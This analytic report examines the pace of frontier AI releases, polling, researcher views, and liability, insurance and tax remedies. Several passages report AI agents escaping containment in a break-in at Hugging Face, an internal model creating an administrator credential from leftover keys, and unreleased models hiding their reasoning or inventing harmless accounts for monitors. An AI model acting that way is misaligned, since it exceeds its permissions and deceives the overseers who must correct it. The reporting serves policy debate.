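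Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they had six days on OpenAI's premises to study an incident in which agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. Eight days later, on 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

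The pause shows that OpenAI will accept some delay after a serious and public failure. It had selfish reasons to pause, because a second break-in could have driven away customers and added to its legal trouble, which now includes a lawsuit by California. Whether four weeks were enough depends on how well the new safeguards worked, which can't be determined from the dates alone. However, OpenAI knew that the danger extended beyond the model it had shut down. On 19 July, another internal model, from the same family as Astra, had used key material left by earlier agents to create a new administrator credential.

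### A call to slow down, then new models

*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes two weeks around the start of June in which both companies published warnings about the speed of AI progress, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidentially to go public.

On 12 September, nine days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents at Hugging Face had done little damage only because their abilities were limited. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

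Within a week, Reuters reported in The Straits Times that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Some financial pressure also worked against a launch. People familiar with the discussions said the company was weighing spending on new models against profitability, because rising interest rates had made investors more concerned about when profits would arrive. Some investors saw little threat from Astra, since large companies take a long time to replace a supplier.

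Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after the essay and ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Parekh notes that both companies charged the same list price for these models, $40 per million output tokens.

Releasing Fable 5.2 did not break the commitment in Amodei's essay. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and the only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own was admitting outside evaluators. Companies were to limit their speed by coordinating with each other, with government help where necessary. The launch therefore does not show whether his call was sincere, since, like the warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, it is consistent with a company wanting either a common rule or good publicity.

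The launch may also have been the right decision. If Fable 5.2 was safer than the models it replaced, a delay would have kept customers on worse ones. Anthropic could also have slowed its development in September and still released a model that was almost finished by then. Reuters did not name the model under discussion, so it may not have been Fable 5.2. The available evidence does not show when Anthropic finished the model or what its tests found between then and 9 November. If the model was ready in September, Anthropic held it for weeks while a rival gained ground, but if it was ready only in late October, Anthropic tested it only briefly.

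### Models that stay inside the company

The strongest models of late 2026 are not on sale. Mills reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release them. According to Mills's sources, internal tests showed that these models are hard or impossible to contain, and some hide their reasoning or invent a harmless account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders expect to find a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

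When a company holds back its best model, that is evidence of restraint, because a company that cared only about sales would be eager to sell it. But an unreleased model may also be too expensive to run for millions of customers, or unfinished, and holding it back now doesn't show what the company will decide in the end. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety, but worried employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

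A developer that keeps a model internal also gives up less than it might seem to, because it can still use the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present the public with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what a subscriber paying $200 a month could use in that time. Some benefits can therefore spread without a release, but the company chooses which problems the model works on.

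A developer's most valuable internal use of a model is probably building the next one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work. METR examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

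A ban on public release would leave nearly all of this acceleration in place, and could add to it by freeing chips for research. The risk of an accident during training or internal use would also remain. Holding a model back mainly protects the public from misuse by customers, but it also denies people the model's benefits. A developer can go further, as OpenAI did when it shut down its research model and paused training, but one that delays a launch may do neither.

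The estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy whether faster rivals are dangerous or merely competitors.

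In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

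### Release intervals and testing times

Data on every release would be better evidence than a few well-known cases. The simplest measure is the time between major versions. OpenAI released GPT-5 about 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra 13 months after GPT-5. Smaller upgrades come much faster. GPT-6 Astra came five to nine weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra came about ten weeks after that.

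Short intervals between releases do not prove that a company is rushing. Companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, and frequent small upgrades may be safer than rare large ones. Faster research would also shorten the intervals, even if every model spent just as long in testing. The time between finishing a model and releasing it is the relevant measure, but companies rarely publish it.

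The time outsiders get is slightly easier to trace.

| What outsiders examined | Time taken |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, before release in 2023 | About six months |
| o3, before release in 2025 | Less than a week for some testers |
| Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Review published 29 days after the report |
| Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research | Review published 10–14 weeks after the report |
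| Hugging Face break-in | Six days on OpenAI's premises |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report on automated research | Review published 9–14 weeks after the report |
| Acceleration of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks |

*Time spent on outside tests, reviews and investigations. The ranges reflect reports dated only by month.*

The rows measure different things, so they do not form a trend. Evaluators may take longer to review a written report than to test a model because they have other work, and they may tell the company about a problem long before they publish. Still, the public often gets an independent opinion too late for it to affect the release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and dated its sabotage report 11 February. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release.

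Late reviews can still contain serious criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The evaluators objected that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. They also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Six months later, they estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

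That acceleration makes slow reviews less useful. METR published its opinion of the 15 July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic's models improved as much in those 16 weeks as they previously would have in more than seven months.

Companies can publish their own safety documents late, too. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) included the company's explanation that it was still gathering feedback before a full release. Google may have finished the safety tests before the launch and written them up afterwards, but customers who were already using the model had no way to check.

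A useful dataset would record when each model finished training, when employees first used it, when outside tests began and ended, and when customers got access. It would need to include models that companies delayed or never released, because leaving them out would make developers look hastier than they are. Researchers could then test whether developers release finished models sooner after a rival's launch, and whether the models with the shortest testing times cause more incidents.

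## What the public, users and AI workers say about the pace

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Yet about half of American adults use chatbots, and more than a billion people worldwide use AI. An experiment on social media suggests how people can sincerely want a product and also wish that it would spread more slowly.

### Polls on the speed of AI

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 63% thought AI was developing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The figure was 65%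 in a YouGov poll for The Economist (YouGov, 2026) and 59% in a Fox News poll of registered voters (RealClearPolling, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*).

| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use of AI | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | Advance of AI | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
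| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Advance of AI | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Development of AI in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

*Americans' views of the pace of AI. Except for Pew, the last column is what remains after the other answers.*

Fox News asked about the use of AI and the other pollsters asked about its progress, but the answers were similar. Many respondents probably don't distinguish between development, deployment and diffusion, so the polls can't show whether people want slower training, later releases or less AI at work.

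Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, while 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure. About the same share in both polls said "too fast." People without a firm view may therefore tend to call the pace about right when they have to choose.

Public concern also predates the July break-in at Hugging Face, since the overall figures were similar before and after it. But the parties may have moved apart. YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans considered AI too fast, while in AP-NORC's later poll the figures were 76% and 54%. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has opposed a slowdown because it could give China an advantage. This argument may have persuaded some Republicans, although differences between the two polls could also explain the wider gap.

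### What people would give up

None of these questions mentioned a downside of going slower, but one in the 2025 Axios Harris poll did. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% preferred faster breakthroughs, even with mistakes.

The prospect of delay did not deter most people, but the question assumed that going slowly would get AI right, whereas in practice testing might only lower the chance of an accident. People might also answer differently if asked about a two-year delay to a cancer treatment.

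AP-NORC asked about jobs and China as separate priorities for the government. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about 8 in 10 adults called protecting workers extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Slightly under half said so of competing with China. Since 64% think AI is developing too fast, some of them must also want to compete with China. They might support a slowdown only if China joined it. But respondents could call every goal important, so the poll doesn't show how many would accept a Chinese lead in return for slower progress.

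To measure the effect of wording, a pollster would have to split a sample at random and mention China, lost jobs or a delayed medicine to only one half. Comparing separate polls cannot isolate that effect.

Some respondents may mean that AI is moving too fast for the institutions that oversee it. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop it responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. People with these doubts might accept faster progress under a regulator they trusted.

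### Divided researchers

AI researchers also disagree about how fast AI should advance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, found them divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals about when to build artificial general intelligence. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Only about ten respondents (9%) were safety researchers, so their answers are a very rough guide to their field.

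Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about what to do, and some thought certain remedies might be worse than the problem. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at frontier developers, who see more of the newest systems but may also have joined them because they expected rapid progress.

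All these researchers gave their views before METR estimated, in November 2026, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Their preferences may have changed since.

### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures soon after its release, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to create the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

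The signatories want the means to slow AI down if that becomes necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They argue that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society might need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow all of them together.

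Several company leaders signed, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Many of the other prominent signatories work on safety, and the signatories are not a random sample of AI workers. Signing was voluntary, so the count leaves out employees who disagreed with the statement, as well as those who shared its view but never heard of it or preferred to stay out of the debate. If 20,000 people were eligible, the 1,324 signatures would represent about 7% of them, but true support could be anywhere from that share to nearly 100%.

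A leader's signature could make it safer for employees to sign, or make them feel they should. On the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want companies to be able to slow down together, but they aren't good evidence of what pace would suit everyone else.

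### Using AI while wanting it to slow down

In Pew's survey, 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Those figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, were in both groups. The overlap is probably much larger. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, but 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

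One explanation is that a single user has almost no influence on the pace of AI development. Someone who gives up a chatbot loses its help without slowing its developer. People may also like the models they already use and fear the ones that come next.

A product can also make life worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Next, they asked how much the student would need if the other participants at the same university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participants to leave together.

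The choices could have real consequences. The researchers used a payment method that rewards honest answers and told the students that the joint deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of those at their university signed up.

| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student, when others have been paid to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
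| All participants together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

*Average answers of active users in the social media experiment.*

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found in *Product market traps in social media* that about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave the platform. The average TikTok user was $24 worse off than if TikTok didn't exist. Leaving alone would have made them another $55 worse off, so being the only one without the app was $79 worse than TikTok not existing. Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for staying.

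To check whether students simply disliked technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Users still valued those apps even when everyone would lose them together. The results may not apply to all social media users, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. In response to hypothetical questions about other products, many consumers said they would prefer companies to release new versions less often.

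Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that chatbot users would need about $124.50 on average to give up AI tools for a month. They asked each person about giving up access while others kept it, as in the first stage of the social media experiment. If chatbots make non-users worse off, as TikTok does, the answers overstate what people gain from chatbots existing. If chatbots are more like map apps, the overstatement may be small.

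### Parents who would ban the AI they buy

The closest equivalent for AI is *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), whose two main experiments involved 1,992 parents of teenagers. The first took place in the United States, and the second also included parents from Britain and Canada. Parents stated how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child, worth $60. Some parents could receive the subscription, so they had a reason to answer honestly. As the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20% to 80%, the average amount parents would pay rose by more than 60%.

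In the first experiment, all parents read that AI can improve students' writing while they use it. Half also read about a study in which students who had used AI scored nearly 20% lower on a reasoning test taken without it. The warning made parents more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but hardly changed what they would pay. Among parents who read it, 57% would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of those who didn't.

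This resembles the social media trap, since a parent may buy AI for a child to keep up with classmates while wishing that none of the children had it. When parents who supported a ban but let their own child use AI were asked follow-up questions, falling behind was the most common kind of reason they gave, though only about a fifth mentioned it.

The evidence is also weaker than for TikTok because the question about a ban was hypothetical and no payment depended on the answers. About half the potential participants failed a comprehension check and did not continue. The fear of falling behind may be strongest in schools and workplaces, where people compete with others who use AI, and absent when someone asks a chatbot for recipes.

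People who fear falling behind may buy a new model once others have it, even if they would have preferred that everyone wait. Strong sales to them therefore do not prove that they wanted an early release. An experiment could test for this preference by asking users of several chatbots to choose between receiving money and having the next model delayed by six months for everyone.

### How far to trust the majority

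A majority can misjudge the risks of AI, and a little information can change its view, as the warning to parents did. A description of a medical breakthrough might move opinion the other way. The public also knows little about unreleased models, which could be more dangerous or more useful than released ones.

A large majority can also have less at stake in total than the minority. In AP-NORC's results, people who thought AI was moving too fast outnumbered those who thought it was moving too slowly by eight to one. But the 27% who were satisfied with the pace might also lose from a slowdown. If so, a slowdown would do more harm than good if those who stood to lose had more than about 1.8 times as much at stake per person as those who stood to gain. Differences of that size are plausible. In the chatbot survey, regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users',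 after adjustment for other differences between them. But people who expect AI to take their jobs or endanger their children may feel equally strongly the other way.

Polls can't include people who are not yet born. Waiting some decades would do them little harm, so they might agree with today's majority that AI is moving too fast but want a much longer delay than that majority would accept. They might prefer more speed where faster progress shortens a dangerous period.

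The four polls on pace also leave out everyone outside the United States. Someone with no doctor nearby could gain far more from a cheap medical chatbot than an American with good health care, and in Jones's model, poorer people should accept more risk for growth. Yet faster progress at the frontier may do little for poorer countries. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 68% of the foreign-policy experts surveyed expected productivity gains to concentrate in advanced economies or among a few private actors. 64% thought that developers would have to build AI that needs less data, energy and computing power for the Global South to benefit meaningfully. If they are right, these countries would gain more from cheaper models than from earlier frontier releases, which would still expose them to any global catastrophe.

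## Liability, insurance and taxes

People who buy nothing from an AI company have little influence on when it releases a model, but they may be able to sue if the model injures them. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to test for longer, and the strength of that reason depends on how much of the harm the company would have to pay for. More liability does not always move the release date closer to the one that is best for society.

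### How much a company must pay before it waits

In the six-month testing example, waiting costs the company $600 million in profit and reduces expected damage by $1 billion. The company therefore waits only if it bears at least 60% of the damage. It initially bears 10%, so a law that quadrupled its share to 40% would make it pay more after an accident but wouldn't change its release date.

Making the company liable for all the harm may not be enough either. Suppose its assets are worth $50 billion, half of the $100 billion an accident would cost. It cannot lose more than it has, so cutting the chance of an accident from 2% to 1% reduces its expected losses by at most $500 million, and it releases the model immediately. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to take care and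 too much reason to engage in risky activities. It also has little reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

The largest developers could probably pay for a $100 billion accident. Anthropic, for example, was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. But a $10 trillion disaster would cost almost six times that much, and the company's value would probably collapse when the victims needed the money.

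Full liability can also delay a model for too long, because the company ignores what users lose by waiting. That happened in the version of the example where users would lose $1.5 billion. If U is the users' loss in millions of dollars, the share of the damage that would always lead the company to the right decision is

600/(200 + U)

This is 86% when users would lose $500 million and 35% when they would lose $1.5 billion. Full liability is exactly right only if users would lose $400 million, which is also the amount that would go to the company's rivals. A court could hardly cut an injured person's compensation because other people found the product useful. A government could instead keep full liability and reward useful releases separately, for example with prizes for medical applications.

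If users would lose only $100 million, the right share is 200%, or double damages. The main distortion in this case is business stealing, which makes the company hurry even if it pays for all the harm. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, cite Baumann and Heine (2013), who similarly argue that damages beyond compensation could offset the competitive pressure that makes innovators release products too early.

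### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. American law already imposes strict liability for uncommon activities that can create large risks to others even when people are careful, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to both.

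Negligence can work better against a company with too few assets. Suppose a court would accept six months of testing as reasonable care. A company that waits then owes nothing, even if an accident happens later, while one that releases early has a 2% chance of losing everything. If the company has $50 billion in assets, waiting saves it an expected $1 billion, which is enough to make it wait. This advantage disappears if victims also have to prove that testing would have prevented the accident, because testing would prevent only half of the accidents.

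| Rule | Company's assets | Saving from waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 billion or more | $1 billion | Wait |
| Strict liability | $50 billion | $500 million | Release now |
| Negligence, for any accident after an early release | $50 billion | $1 billion | Wait |
| Negligence, only for accidents that testing would have prevented | $50 billion | $500 million | Release now |

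*Effect of two liability rules in the six-month example, where waiting costs the company $600 million in profit.*

Negligence is harder for courts to apply because they have to decide how long a careful company would test a kind of model that nobody has built before. A court that weighed everyone's interests correctly would find an early release reasonable when users would lose $1.5 billion by waiting, so the company would not delay needlessly. But if the court relied on industry custom and every rival tested for a week, it might accept a week as reasonable.

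Strict liability avoids that judgement. It also gives the company a reason to look for precautions no court would know to demand. Because the company still pays for the 1% risk that remains after testing, it may decide not to release a very dangerous model.

### Charging for a disaster before it happens

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, identifies two main gaps in American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only in limited circumstances. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that the second gap matters because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and Weil wrote in the magazine Noema that even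 an accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, after which additional deaths would cost the company nothing.

Weil would therefore charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller, related accident occurs. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, after which the company would pay nothing. The company would expect to pay $20 million in ordinary damages for the smaller accident, while the disaster's expected cost to society is $1 billion. If the court added $50 billion in punitive damages to the smaller accident, the company would expect to pay $1.02 billion, which equals the total expected harm.

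Few companies could pay $51 billion for a $1 billion accident, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Weil's framework also requires liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by Weil in February.

Punitive damages could lead companies to prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without preventing the disaster. In the example, a measure that halved the chance of the smaller accident but left the disaster just as likely would save the company $510 million in expected payments while reducing expected harm by only $10 million. A reply in the online comments on Weil's summary accepts this objection and recommends basing punitive damages largely on how closely the two risks are linked. Preventing the smaller accident would then save the company a lot only if it also made the disaster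 less likely. But a court would have to estimate that link for a disaster that has never happened.

Weil acknowledges in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI that the proposal also fails if a catastrophe comes without any smaller accidents first. Weil also accepts there that a company advancing the frontier may make its rivals hurry and take less care, and that courts could not reasonably hold it liable for what those rivals do. Gan's racing model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If each company counted all the hazard it added, as it would under perfect liability, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. A common rule would reduce it to 6%.

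Proving what caused the harm is another obstacle. If a criminal uses two AI models and some ordinary hacking software to rob a bank, the bank may be unable to show which of them made the robbery possible. The criminal probably can't pay for the damage. Galasso and Luo cite work by Hay and Spier on cases like this, where users harm third parties but can't afford the damages. Making the manufacturer pay what the user cannot is sometimes best, but under other conditions it is better to hold only the user liable.

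Some harms are too small per victim to justify a lawsuit. If AI-written scams take $20 each from a million people, the losses total $20 million, but no victim would gain by hiring a lawyer. Other harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in news, may not give anyone a legal claim.

Because of these gaps, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung treat liability as a "gap-filler" until the government introduces proper regulation. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main policy problem. Liability also has a practical advantage over a fixed testing period, because it lets the company, which knows most about its model, decide how much testing is worthwhile. That advantage is greatest for accidents serious enough to sue over but small enough for the company to pay for.

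### Insurance that rewards testing

Compulsory insurance could make a company with $50 billion in assets behave as if it could pay for the whole $100 billion accident. A policy covering all the damage would be expected to cost the insurer $2 billion if the company released the model untested and $1 billion if it tested first. If the insurer charged those amounts, the company would save $1 billion in premiums by testing first, more than the $600 million it would lose from the delay.

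Insurance encourages a company to test only if the insurer checks the tests and adjusts its price to match. If the insurer charged the same premium whether or not the company tested, the company would have even less reason to test than without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the accident. Insurers usually set prices from records of past claims, and no such records exist for the worst AI accidents.

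Insurers have been wary of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. A month earlier, the newspaper's sources had said that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of them thought the true figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million would equal 0.3% of the damage in the example.

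If no insurer will sell the required cover, compulsory insurance becomes a ban. A ban may be right for a model that could kill millions of people. But an insurer pays for accidents and receives none of the benefit to users, so it may also refuse to cover a model that society would be better off having.

### What a tax would have to measure

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others. The company in the example bears 10% of the damage, so the tax would be 90% of the expected total, or $1.8 billion if it releases the model now and $900 million if it tests first. Waiting saves it $900 million in tax and $100 million in its own expected losses, so it waits. The government collects the tax before anything goes wrong, so the tax works even though the company could not pay for an accident and a victim might be unable to prove the cause.

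To set this tax, a regulator must know the chance of an accident with and without testing, the damage it would do and the share of that damage the company already expects to bear. Suppose the regulator thinks testing prevents only half as much damage as it does. Waiting then saves the company $450 million in tax and $100 million in its own expected losses. That total is less than the $600 million that waiting costs it, so it releases too early. Experts' estimates of the probabilities of AI catastrophes differ by far more than a factor of two. Companies may also have private beliefs about the risk that make their response to a tax hard to predict.

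Taxing something easy to measure, such as revenue or the number of tokens sold, would avoid these estimates but would tax a harmless homework helper at the same rate as a model that can hack into hospitals. Acemoglu and Lensman found a similar weakness in a uniform tax on all sectors. A sales tax would also miss models that a company uses only internally, and could even speed up their development if lower sales freed up chips for research.

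Like full liability, even a correct Pigouvian tax makes a company account for the harm to others but not the benefits. The tax would make the company wait even if users would lose $1.5 billion from the delay. The government could spend the revenue on what Gans calls harm mitigation, such as better cybersecurity and tools against misinformation. These would reduce the damage from an accident, and therefore the tax needed.

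### When liability drove suppliers away

Liability can deprive patients of useful products, as the history of medical implants shows. In the 1980s, DuPont and other large companies sold plastics and silicone to implant makers. Vitek, the leading producer of a jaw implant that had proved faulty, went bankrupt in 1990. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money. Many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers because the revenue was small compared with the possible damages.

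Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after 1990. They excluded the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits so that problems with those products would not distort the result. Patents on the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Gans, who cites the version published in 2022, gives 35%. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This suggests that the loss of suppliers, and not just weaker demand for implants, contributed to the decline.

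Congress exempted most suppliers of materials from liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not calculate how many injuries the fall in innovation might have prevented, so the study does not show that liability was too strict overall.

Like DuPont, AI developers sell a general-purpose input to thousands of businesses, many of them small enough to go bankrupt after an accident. Developers might stop selling to medical or legal startups if courts made them pay for their customers' mistakes, while still serving everyone else. Galasso and Luo found no fall in the suppliers' own plastics patents, even at DuPont. Likewise, an AI developer that withdrew from a few risky uses might keep improving its models just as quickly.

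In other settings, more liability has gone with more innovation. Liability raises the price of a risky product, but it also increases demand for safety. Galasso and Luo describe a study by Viscusi and Moore in which large American companies that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment.

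Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, distinguish the effect of lawsuits on invention from their effect on product releases. After lawsuits over a type of medical device, the companies sued and others selling that type became less likely to introduce new products. The abstract reports that the effect did not spread to other types and that patenting did not slow. Lawsuits also alert customers to a danger, so weaker demand may explain part of the fall in new products. If AI companies reacted the same way, liability would slow deployment much more than development, so it would do little to prevent an accident inside a company.

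### American states sue OpenAI

American courts have not yet settled how these rules apply to AI, and state governments are now testing several legal theories. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive over harm it attributes to ChatGPT, including a teenager's suicide. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, which means interference with rights the public shares (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Florida wants damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

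California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, and therefore the testing of unreleased models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state also argues that people who depend on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments, which is also the economists' argument about externalities. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

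California is asking for penalties and court orders, not compensation for the victims. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has told investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, about five minutes of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion a year. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion.

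California also wants OpenAI to give up any profit from the alleged violations. This would reduce the reward for haste without requiring an estimate of the harm, but it may be impossible to say how much profit came from an internal test. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could slow the company more than the penalties would. The case was less than three weeks old on 5 December, and the state's claims remain allegations.

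### Strict liability in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract, and a criminal's involvement does not reduce what they owe for a defect.

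Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

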